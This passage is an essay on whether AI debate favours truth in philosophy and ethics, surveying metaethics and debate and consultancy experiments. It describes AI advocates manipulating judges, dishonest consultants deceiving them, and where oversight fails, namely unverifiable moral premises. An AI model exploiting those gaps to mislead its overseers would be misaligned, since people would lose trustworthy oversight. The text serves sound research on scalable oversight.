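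This can be a respectable reply, and it can make the theory much more credible. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 2% chance that the consequence is true and a 5% chance that the refutation contains a mistake elsewhere. The judge can then give the total view a probability of at most 7%. If the defender persuades the judge to raise the 2% to 30%, the limit rises to 35%, and the total view is a serious candidate again.

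A defender can also give up a premise. Fischer and Tognazzini discuss a good example, which concerns a fawn that dies in agony in a forest fire. No human caused the fire and nobody ever learns of the death. The argument, slightly shortened, is:

1. The fawn died in agony.
2. The world would have been no worse if this had not happened.
3. A morally perfect creator who could leave a horror out of the world without making the world worse would leave it out.
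4. An omnipotent creator could have left this one out.
5. So no omnipotent and morally perfect being created the world.

Van Inwagen, a theist, rejects premise 3. He thinks God may have a good reason to allow some animal suffering, because preventing all of it would take constant miracles, which would make the world badly irregular. God would then have to draw a line between the horrors to prevent and the horrors to allow. If there is no exactly right place for the line, any choice is arbitrary, and the fawn's death may simply be one of the horrors God allowed. Preventing it would have made the world no worse, but the same would be true of the next horror, and so on.

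This reply has a drawback, because premise 3 sounds obvious and an atheist can say that one more rescued fawn would not have made the world noticeably irregular. But the argument is now about whether vague boundaries excuse a perfect being, which most judges have never thought about. Fischer and Tognazzini also think that van Inwagen's reply leaves room for another argument from evil that he has not answered.

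The logic of the argument does not determine which premise to give up. If it is valid, the probability of its conclusion must be at least:

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)

Here each d is the probability that one of the premises is false. A judge with 10% doubt about each premise must give the conclusion at least 60%. But someone who starts out 90% sure that God made the world can run the calculation backwards and infer that their doubts about the premises must add up to at least 90 points, whether all on premise 3 or spread over several. Both people are consistent. In debates about a story, a verified quotation can stop an advocate from denying what is in the story, but there is nothing to quote about what a perfect being would do.

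### Wei Dai and Geoffrey Irving on bad arguments

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what developers would have to show before they could rely on debate to make an AI system safe. One assumption is that the people whose judgments go into training give good enough answers. Wei Dai, whom Forethought describes as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and on the philosophy of philosophy, questioned this in the comments on the online version. He feared that debaters would ask people questions unlike any they had considered, and that people would then either give confused answers or fall back on philosophical reasoning, which is slow.

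Dai also said that people are prone to accept wrong philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He cited the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and added that analytic philosophers disagree strongly among themselves and rarely change their minds. He hoped that people left to themselves could still make progress, but thought the process "probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure."

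Suppose three claims can't all be true, but each sounds about equally plausible when heard alone. A judge who hears and accepts the first two will reject the third, while a judge who starts with the last two will reject the first. If both are reluctant to change their minds, they will end up with different philosophies because of the order in which they heard the claims, and a skilled advocate could choose that order.

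Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal and a co-author of the safety case, broadly agreed that this was a concern but thought it less likely to be fatal. He wanted debate systems to report uncertainty when a question is too unlike those people usually answer well. He referred Dai to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post that treats a person's answers as partly random and discusses how a system could also cope with mistakes people make consistently. Random mistakes are easy to deal with by asking more people. If 101 judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the judges all share the same bad intuition, adding more of them doesn't help.

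Irving then drew an analogy with physics. Newton's theory is wrong at very high speeds, but it works well across a wide range of cases, and physicists saw signs of its limits long before they had relativity to replace it. Similarly, people may have a theory A that is right about many questions, while AI systems have a better theory B that debate can't convey to people. Debaters could still convince a judge that a particular question lies outside the range where theory A is reliable, and the judge would then decline to answer it.

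In population ethics, for example, the average and total views never disagree about two outcomes with the same number of people, because the total is the average multiplied by that number. A judge who can't tell which view is right could use either for choices that leave the number of people unchanged, and decline to use them when the number changes, since the views can then conflict. This also fits Laughlin's finding that groups are better at rejecting errors than at recognizing the truth. But two theories can agree because they share a mistake, and a follower of Kant would deny these views' shared assumption that only welfare matters.

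Dai had already raised this difficulty. He wrote that people can see that some of their formal theories fail on certain questions but can't say exactly where the theories are right. He expected a disaster if developers built a debate system that relied on Newtonian physics where it should have relied on human judgment, especially if anyone was trying to exploit the errors.

Irving admitted that his solution limits what people can do with AI, since the systems would know things their users couldn't use. He thought this acceptable unless success requires perfect answers, for example because competing AI systems would punish anyone who lacked them. The method in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* similarly gives no answer to some questions, and the post version concedes that the method would not be very useful if this happened too often. If most of the important questions in ethics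 were like this, debate would be safe to use on philosophy mainly because it would seldom produce an answer.

Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would explain subtle truths to the judge, and expected them to manipulate the judge in opposite directions. A member of the team behind the safety case replied that if debaters can lose over a single inconsistency, they can't hide one among many other claims, but was unsure whether this would be enough. It should help against careless liars, but less against a false theory whose defenders have already removed the inconsistencies, or against someone who has learned which consequences a judge can be talked into accepting.

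Another commenter in the thread thought that Dai's worry conflated two kinds of question. Some questions have answers that merely take a lot of work to find, and that problem will probably arise in technical subjects before it does in philosophy. The commenter held that ethics and decision theory have no ground truth, and that people have to decide what they want by weighing their intuitions against one another.

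## The view that ethics has no truth independent of what people would accept

The commenter distinguished questions whose true answer is hard to find from questions that have no true answer. For example, whether White can force a win at chess has a definite answer, but finding it would take an absurd amount of computing. Whether chess is a better game than Go may have no answer, and someone choosing between them has to work out what she wants from a game. The commenter thought ethics was like choosing between the two games.

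If so, a debate about ethics can't favor the true side, because neither side is true. But the commenter also sympathized with the fear that people could squander most of the future's value by choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation. It is hard to see what would make a kind of deliberation wrong if ethics has no truth of any sort. Perhaps the fear is that people would end up with values they would reject if they reflected better, but then ethics does have a standard of correctness, one that depends on people.

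The commenter considered this danger separate from the technical problem of getting debate to work. UK AISI, the British government institute whose post prompted the exchange, also separated the two. The system it outlines would answer conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, but not questions that involve value judgments.

### Truth as what people would accept

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, feelings of approval and judgments about what is good. People who deny realism can still say that someone is mistaken in thinking something right. On the kind of view Street describes, someone who believes that members of another group deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that belief after testing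 it against everything else he values.

Roderick Firth proposed a very demanding version in 1952. His ideal observer theory holds that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer knows every nonmoral fact and is "omnipercipient," or roughly, able to picture all of them vividly. Firth said that a plausible description of such an observer would be a "partial description of God." Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that people have no clear way of knowing how this observer would react and no clear reason to care. Ben-Moshe prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, whom people construct by imagining how a well-informed person with no stake in the matter would see them. A spectator imagined by slaveholders might be impartial only among slaveholders, so Ben-Moshe requires one who considers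 everybody the act affects.

John Rawls's reflective equilibrium is a method and does not by itself define moral truth. A person starts with considered judgments, those she makes when she is informed and calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for general principles that explain them, then revises judgments and principles until they agree. Ideally she considers every plausible principle and all the arguments for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports that Rawls did not think the method presupposes objective moral truths, though some realists use it to look for them. The method becomes an attitude-dependent view if one adds that a moral claim is true for a person when she would accept it in equilibrium.

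Jürgen Habermas thought that a person could not work out alone which moral norms are valid. According to Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a discussion decided by reasons alone. They would all have to accept, without coercion, how general observance of the norm would affect each person's interests and values. He held that agreement on a factual claim is only evidence that the claim is true, while agreement on a moral norm helps make the norm valid. He called moral rightness analogous to truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* objects that he never explained the analogy. An AI debate differs greatly from the discussion he had in mind, since a single judge decides and the advocates are trying to win.

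### What a truth advantage would be

Under moral realism, a truth advantage means the same thing in ethics as it does in the dispute about time. The definition of moral truth doesn't guarantee that true positions are easier to argue persuasively, so a realist who expects them to be has to explain why.

If a moral claim is true when the judge would accept it under ideal conditions, as an attitude-dependent view holds, then the true side wins every debate held under those conditions, and W, the share of debates that the true side wins, is 1 by definition. Real debates take place under much worse conditions, so the truth advantage in them depends on how well the judge's verdict after an hour predicts what the same judge would think after ideal reflection.

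It also depends on whose reflection counts. Suppose that, on ideal reflection, 60 of 100 judges would conclude that people may break a promise to save a stranger some trouble, and 40 would conclude that they may not. If each judge's own equilibrium determines what is true for that judge, an advocate who convinces all 100 that breaking the promise is permissible has led 40 of them away from the truth. W is then 0.6, and it could reach 1 only if the judges disagreed with one another. Firth and Habermas avoid this result by requiring that every ideal observer, or everyone concerned, would agree. But where ideal judges would remain split, neither answer meets their standard.

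If there is no moral truth, W has nothing to measure. Error theorists hold that moral claims try to describe moral facts and that no such facts exist. Emotivists held that moral claims express attitudes and don't describe anything. On either view, neither advocate is defending a moral truth. Some of their premises can still be true or false. An argument for the death penalty may rest on the claim that executions deter murder, for example, and an opponent may win by showing that they don't. But once the judge has the facts right and has consistent values, any further belief shift is only a change in what the judge favors.

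Bentham's Bulldog argues that attitude-dependent truths would be easier for AI systems to find, because what people would care about in other circumstances can be verified. This is right about modest changes of circumstance, since researchers could give someone a month to think and then ask again. But they could not make her omniscient, so they would have to extrapolate what she would care about if she were. If reflection has a single result, ethics on an attitude-dependent view looks more like solving chess than choosing a game, because an answer exists but would take too much computation to find.

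### The same two arguments in a different order

Suppose Maria is about to spend $5,000 on music lessons for her daughter, and the money could instead save the life of a stranger's child in another country. She is judging a debate about whether paying for the lessons would be wrong.

One advocate imagines carrying a $5,000 violin and seeing a child drowning in a pond. She would have to go in, even if it ruined the violin. The child abroad is in just as much danger, and distance can't make a life worth less, so it is wrong to buy the lessons.

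The other advocate argues that a mother who gave up her daughter's lessons whenever a stranger needed the money more would be treating her daughter like a stranger. Loving a child means putting her first in some things, so Maria may buy the lessons.

Maria is honest and wants her views to be consistent. Like most people, she also prefers to keep a conclusion she already accepts if she reasonably can. If she hears about the pond first, she concludes that a stranger's life matters more than music lessons. When she then hears about love, she decides that she can put her daughter first with her time and attention, but not with money that another child needs to live. If she hears about love first, she concludes that parents may favor their own children. When she then hears about the pond, she agrees that she would have to ruin the violin, but decides that she has a duty in an emergency in front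 of her that she does not have toward the world's endless need.

Maria has heard the same arguments in both cases, and either way her views are consistent. Rawls acknowledged that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of reflection may affect where it ends. Order effects have shown up even among professional philosophers, but defenders of Rawls's method reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone who knows about these effects can compensate for them.

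Maria could compensate for the effect of the order by going through the arguments again, in both orders, until the order stops mattering. If she always reaches the same answer this way, that answer is true for her, and the other order misled her. But if a coin toss had decided who spoke first in her original debate, the true side would have won only half the time. It would win every ideal debate and still have no advantage in a real one like hers.

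But her first commitment may survive any amount of rethinking. An attitude-dependent theorist could then say that Maria's question has no answer, because a claim is true for her only if she would accept it by every reasonable route. This seems the more honest response, though it may leave few truths about the moral questions people argue over. The theorist could instead say that whatever she ends up believing is true for her. The winning argument would then always have a true conclusion, but only because the truth would depend on which advocate happened to speak first. Wei Dai worried that wrong arguments could persuade people permanently, but in Maria's case there may be nothing to make either argument wrong.

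### Street's evolutionary argument

A realist can say that Maria's question has an answer that doesn't depend on what she concludes after reflection. But the realist has difficulty explaining why what seems plausible to Maria should have anything to do with that answer.

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has influenced what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favor is a reason to return it. Ancestors with such tendencies left more descendants. Street suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, males would often feel called on to kill offspring that were not their own, and people's considered moral judgments would also be very different. She grants that the evolutionary details are speculative and says her argument holds only if the outline is roughly right.

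Realists then have to explain how this influence relates to moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there is no relation, Street says, hoping to have reached the truth is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. The boat might get there, but only by luck. Street argues that reflection doesn't solve the problem, because people can test a moral judgment only against the facts and their other moral judgments, and those other judgments have the same suspect origin.

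Realists can say instead that natural selection favored people who could recognize moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested that humans might have been selected for responding to reasons, just as cheetahs were selected for speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks it is a poor one. People who judge that they should look after their children tend to look after them, which is enough to explain why the judgment spread, whether or not it is true. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't need independent moral truths. Street also thinks it is clearer, and better at explaining why people make these judgments and not others.

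If Street is right, the case for debate about ethics is much weaker under realism. In the rough model of refutation given earlier, truth had the advantage only because the judge accepted true premises more often than false ones. Street's argument removes the reason to expect judges to do this with basic moral premises. Judges could still catch contradictions and factual mistakes. But if two moral theories were both consistent and got the facts right, the one closer to people's evolved attitudes would probably win, whichever was true.

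Street concludes that realism is false. She thinks that evolution supplied many of the attitudes people start with, and that moral truth is whatever survives when people examine those attitudes in light of one another. This would explain why many of the things people evolved to value are valuable.

### How a realist can reply

A realist can try to explain why moral beliefs match moral truths without saying that evolution tracked those truths. The explanation assumes that pain is bad. Animals that disliked pain avoided injury and left more descendants, so humans came to believe that pain is bad. The truth of this belief played no part in its spread, but if pain is bad, evolution was bound to push people toward the truth about it, so they didn't need luck.

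Street answers the case of pain in particular by imagining a patient who has taken a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation of a broken leg. He still has reasons to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it is implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. The realist might say that a sensation someone enjoys isn't pain, because pain is by definition a sensation that the person feeling it is inclined to want stopped. But then the badness of pain depends partly on that person's attitude, which the realist set out to deny.

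The realist could make the same reply with another value, such as survival. A more general objection is that the reply assumes a moral truth in order to explain how people came to know moral truths. This may not be a serious problem, since nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on it at some point. But the reply helps only where people already agree on the moral truth it starts from, and Maria's two advocates don't, so a realist who relied on it would still have no reason to expect the true side to win their debate.

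Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends realism by arguing that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's realism escapes Street's dilemma without relying on tracking, but faces another version of the dilemma.

A common reply, set out in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. It seems crazy to say that what people have reason to believe depends on their attitudes. Street thinks her argument probably does extend to reasons for belief. Readers who find that conclusion incredible have some evidence that the argument is flawed, even if they can't identify the flaw.

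### Why metaphysics is different

Bentham's Bulldog noted that the nature of time does not depend on people's attitudes, even if moral truth does. Even if everyone would accept presentism (the view that only present things exist) after ideal reflection, it could be false, and Marie Curie might exist at an earlier time. So in metaphysics, what people would accept is not true by definition.

A doubt like Street's arises here too. An animal has to deal with the predator in front of it, while last year's predators can't hurt it. This may be why it seems natural to think that only the present is real, and it would seem just as natural if eternalism were true. In the commenter's terms, the dispute about time appears to have a ground truth, but calling it "expensive" may be too optimistic, because nobody knows what computation would find the answer.

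The dispute over moral realism is partly metaphysical. Bentham's Bulldog points out that anyone who claims to know that moral facts reduce to the attitudes people would have after ideal reflection is claiming to know something nobody can verify. Even if Maria would reject moral realism after such reflection, that would not make it false.

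## What gave the true side its advantage in AI debate experiments

In debate experiments on questions with known answers, the true side has usually done better than the false side. These questions were about the plots of science fiction stories, COVID-19, or whether a computer program works. But in each experiment something helped the true side, such as a quotation the judge could trust. Such help may not be available in a debate about ethics or the nature of time.

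### Quotations from a story

The early experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions about stories several thousand words long. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, backed by one to three quotations. Every judge could look at the story for 90 seconds. Some also got the quotations, and others got the quotations and the arguments. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments.

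In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues found no sign that arguments helped judges, even when the writers could answer each other. Judges with little reason to abstain chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without any arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% with the counterarguments as well. These differences were small enough to be chance.

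Quotations favor the truth because a writer can invent an interpretation of a story but can't quote a line that isn't in it. One question asked about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship as saying that its masters would be displeased if the humans arrived damaged, and added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The opponent replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's assurance that its masters only wanted to question and examine the humans.

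Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge, so verified quotations were the only evidence the judge could check. Most of their advocates belonged to a university debate team. Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people and 74% of the consultancies with people. In those consultancies, dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Judges began 91% of the debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer, so prior beliefs explain almost none of these results.

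The quotations in an average debate covered only 3.5% of the story. Consultants quoted more per round than debaters did, but judges learned less from them. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it. In a consultancy, the judge has no opponent to rely on. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

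In these experiments, an opponent's failure to rebut a claim about the story is evidence that the claim is true, because a false claim usually conflicts with some line in the story and the opponent is motivated to find it. The lack of a rebuttal is much weaker evidence in philosophy. If an eternalist can't answer the argument that last year's headache can't exist without hurting, presentism may be true, or there may be an answer that nobody has thought of yet.

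In 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In a debate about a story, a better quotation might have corrected the intuition, but philosophers often have nothing more basic than an intuition to appeal to. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on ethical and political questions, or with judges who already had strong opinions.

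### Why skill helped the true side

It is hard to vary human debaters' skill while holding everything else fixed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question, again with a hidden story and verified quotations. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48% accurate, respectively.

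To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of each argument. A second model, which had not read the story either, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. The researchers did not tell this model which answer was right, so it selected only for persuasiveness.

They then held a tournament and gave each debater two Elo ratings, on the scale that chess players use. C is its rating when it defends correct answers, and I is its rating when it defends incorrect ones. If two copies of the same debater face each other, the predicted share of debates that the true side wins is:

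W = 1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400))

W is above 1/2 exactly when C is above I. By this formula, the AI judges' 76% accuracy corresponds to C being about 200 points above I.

Every model had a higher rating when it defended the correct answer, and the gap was wider for debaters that were more persuasive overall. In consultancy, however, the same method of selection helped consultants more when they were wrong, and judges became less accurate.

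But a further test suggests that much of the advantage came from the quotations. Khan and colleagues repeated the debates with only arguments and then with only quotations. Judges were least accurate with only arguments, because debaters on the false side could lie more easily. They were most accurate with only quotations, so adding arguments helped the false side. The test used a single strong debater, so it doesn't show whether extra skill would still have favored the truth without quotations.

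The researchers limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, they say, a debater on the wrong side could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge who had never read the real story couldn't tell. A well-developed false theory in philosophy resembles such an invented story because it is internally consistent, it fits what the judge has seen, and there is no original to compare it with.

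### Advocates that are bad at lying

Part of the true side's advantage in these experiments may have come from developers training AI models to be honest, which makes it harder for the models to defend an answer they can identify as wrong. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had the wrong side. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong answers partly to reduce this problem.

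Michael and colleagues had also tried GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, as debater and consultant. Their judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer, but in only 74% of those where it argued for the right one. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so poorly that judges rejected them more often than they accepted its right ones. With GPT-4, judges were no more accurate in debates (78%) than in consultancies (80%). When skilled humans argued instead, judges were more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, which is some evidence that judges handle good liars better in debate.

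A handicap like this wouldn't apply to the dispute about time, where a model defending the false view can't identify it as false. So some of the advantage measured with AI debaters would probably disappear in philosophy, even if the judge had just as much to check.

Two later studies, both using questions with known answers, trained debaters to win instead of only selecting their best arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that debate also beat consultancy on the harder questions, by 65.7% to 56.7%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that judges remained more reliable under debate training in mathematics.

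### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient but artificial way to give the advocates more knowledge. In philosophy, the judge can usually read everything the advocates have read, given the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both situations, using AI debaters and AI judges on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

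When an article was hidden from the judge, judges generally did better with a debate than without one, though they did better still when they could read the article. Most of the gain disappeared when there was no hidden article. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than without one, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Debate still beat consultancy on every type of question.

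All the debaters nonetheless had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, including on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. The true side can win even when the arguments hardly help the judge, because the judge may already know the answer. The judge in the ratings tournament was Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, so its own knowledge probably accounts for a good part of the advantage. Judges of philosophical debates also start with opinions, but nobody knows how often those opinions are right.

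Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI adviser defended the answer it would have chosen. This is closer to ordinary use, where people usually let an AI pick its own view. In consultancy, where the adviser has no opponent, judges were about as convinced when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing the wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting the right ones.

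### A critic who is better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why debate sometimes helps a judge who can already see everything. The experiment used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

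They tried five pairs of models. On three, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. On the other two it had no effect. Where the critic helped, two things were true:

1. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, and checked it.

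In one of the pairs where debate failed, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had begun summarizing what the two sides thought instead of working through the problem. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a judge gains nothing from an adviser who knows no more than it does or whose advice it can't use.

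The experiment also bears on the hope that people can recognize better philosophy than they can write. In all five pairs, the stronger model, which served as the critic, was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this didn't predict where debate would help. In the two pairs where debate failed, the judge was already about as good at checking as the critic. Similarly, a reader who can recognize good philosophy may learn nothing from a critic who is no better at recognizing it.

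On the programming problems, the critic's most effective argument was a counterexample, an input that makes the program give the wrong output. Philosophers use counterexamples similarly. The case of ten people in torment who are joined by ten more is a counterexample to the average view of population ethics. But a programming problem specifies the correct output, while in ethics the judge has to decide what the right verdict is, so the second condition is hard to meet. The first condition is even harder to meet, because we would have to know which moral theories are true to find out whether an AI critic is better than its judge at telling true ones from false ones.

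Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement and almost none from later rebuttals. This might not hold in philosophy, where the best reply to an objection often changes how strong the objection looks. The researchers hope critics can also help with subjects such as experimental design, where a plan may contain a hidden flaw, but they did not test this.

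### Contested claims about COVID-19

People already have opinions on philosophical questions, unlike judges assessing claims about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which opinions were strong. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about it and half held skeptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. The AI advocates could cite relevant sources.

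Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views and judges with skeptical views both improved by about 7 points in debate. Debate can therefore help even people with strong opinions, which is encouraging for philosophy.

Judges were misled more often in consultancies, where the consultant had no opponent, than in debates. When the consultant defended the truth to a judge who had started out wrong, 75% of judges ended up right. When the consultant defended a falsehood to a judge who had started out right, 51% ended up wrong. The truth therefore seems to have been easier to argue even without an opponent, although the two figures come from different claims, and the claims that judges got right at first may have had something else in common. Consultancy is still not much use, because consultants defending a falsehood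 misled about half of the judges who had started out right. Among judges with mainstream views, 23% of all consultancies ended with the judge giving up a correct answer, compared with 9% of debates.

Here the truth was public rather than contained in a text the judge couldn't see, and the advocates could cite research that supported it. Advocates in a moral debate could likewise cite studies on whether executions deter murder, but no study could show whether executing people would be wrong even if it deterred murder.

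### Unfamiliar facts and no special access

Carro and colleagues tried to avoid using a hidden text while still asking questions that few judges could answer. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, defended the true and false statements in each pair. The researchers explain that judges would have had stronger opinions on political topics, but that political questions often have no agreed answer to score the judges against. Debates on moral dilemmas have the same limitation.

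People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but barely changed in consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The judges in the debate group began below chance, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. Their final accuracy is therefore a better measure than the 16-point gain, and it is only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also rose, from 52.0% to 63.0%, in another group who read a debate and then discussed it with one another, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

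The debaters had no privileged access to the answers, but they knew much more about the topics than the judges did. They also had to keep their arguments consistent with a general picture of the world. For example, in a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the debater with the false statement had to claim that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. An opponent can badly weaken that claim by citing Concorde. A false philosophical theory of time doesn't conflict with any fact that is so easy to state.

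AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop may have been due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B had a statistically significant drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. The AI judges probably already knew many of the facts, so they had less to learn from the debaters.

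If that is right, debate should help newcomers to philosophy more than professionals, who already know the arguments on both sides. A newcomer may never have heard, for example, the objection to presentism from relativity.

### When the correct judge is outnumbered

Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels of three or seven. Before the debate, the researchers told some judges to start from a true general belief about the topic and others to start from a false one. In a uniform panel, every judge was a copy of the same model.

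The table gives the share of outnumbered judges who gave up their starting answer during the discussion.

| Panel | Outnumbered judge started from the true belief | Outnumbered judge started from the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

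In the uniform panels, judges with the correct answer gave up their answer more often than judges with the wrong one, even though in the three-judge panels they had reported more confidence beforehand. This might mean that the false positions were more persuasive, or that judges with false beliefs followed their instructions more stubbornly, since the researchers had told them both to stay in character and to change their minds if they heard strong enough reasons. After the researchers adjusted for confidence, the difference in the three-judge panels could have been due to chance.

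The pattern reversed in the mixed panels, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% with seven judges. The judges in these panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds helped.

Among human judges, discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Weighting each judge's vote by confidence worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The discussion result fits Laughlin's point about demonstrability, since someone who correctly believes that supersonic airliners once flew can't prove it to strangers in a ten-minute conversation.

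### What a philosophical debate would offer the judge

A judge can check many parts of a philosophical debate, such as whether a quotation from Parfit is accurate, whether two claims contradict each other, or whether an average is calculated correctly. A physicist can confirm what relativity implies about simultaneous events. So one might expect the true side of a philosophical debate to have a smaller version of the advantage seen in the experiments, in proportion to how much of each argument can be checked.

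Unfortunately it may not work that way, because an advocate can choose where to put the falsehood. Take the earlier model of a refutation with three premises, and suppose that the judge can check all of them, accepting true ones 95% of the time and false ones 5% of the time. As before, only the refutation of a true thesis needs a false premise:

False thesis: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

True thesis: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

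Now suppose that one premise is a moral verdict that the judge can't check, and that a skilled advocate can get the judge to accept it 80% of the time whether it is true or false. Someone attacking a true thesis will make this the false premise and keep the other two true:

False thesis: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.72

True thesis: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.72

Judges can still check two-thirds of the argument, but the true side's advantage has disappeared. The model is too pessimistic if judges have some sense of which moral verdicts are true, or if the attacker can't find an argument whose only false premise is the moral one. But finding such an argument is not hard in ethics, where nearly every argument has a moral premise. Checkable evidence gives truth a reliable advantage only when the whole dispute depends on it, as it did when the verification principle failed its own test.

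The sources of advantage in the experiments therefore carry over to philosophy very unevenly.

| Experiment | What seems to have helped the true side | Whether philosophy has it |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round; Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Quotations from the story; the arguments added nothing | Only for questions about what a philosopher wrote |
| Michael and colleagues | A private text that both advocates had read, with verified quotations | No, since no text contains the answer |
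| Khan and colleagues | The same private text and quotations, and probably AI advocates that were bad at defending known falsehoods | No, and an advocate needn't know that its side is false |
| Kenton and colleagues, nothing hidden | Probably the judge's own knowledge and ability to follow a calculation | Yes for logic and arithmetic; otherwise the judge has only intuitions |
| Rahman and colleagues | Public facts, with research to cite | For factual premises, but seldom for the conclusion |
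| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Public facts, from debaters who knew far more than the judge | Debaters may know more arguments, but perhaps not which side is right |
| Elasky and colleagues | A critic better than the judge at spotting errors, and a judge who checked its objections | For contradictions and invalid steps; nobody can yet tell for whole theories |

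## Whether a single AI persuades as well for falsehood as for truth

When a single AI argues for an answer, most of what helped the true side in the debate experiments is missing. Researchers have tested whether true claims are still more persuasive without that help by telling the same AI model to argue for true claims with some people and for false claims with others.

### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

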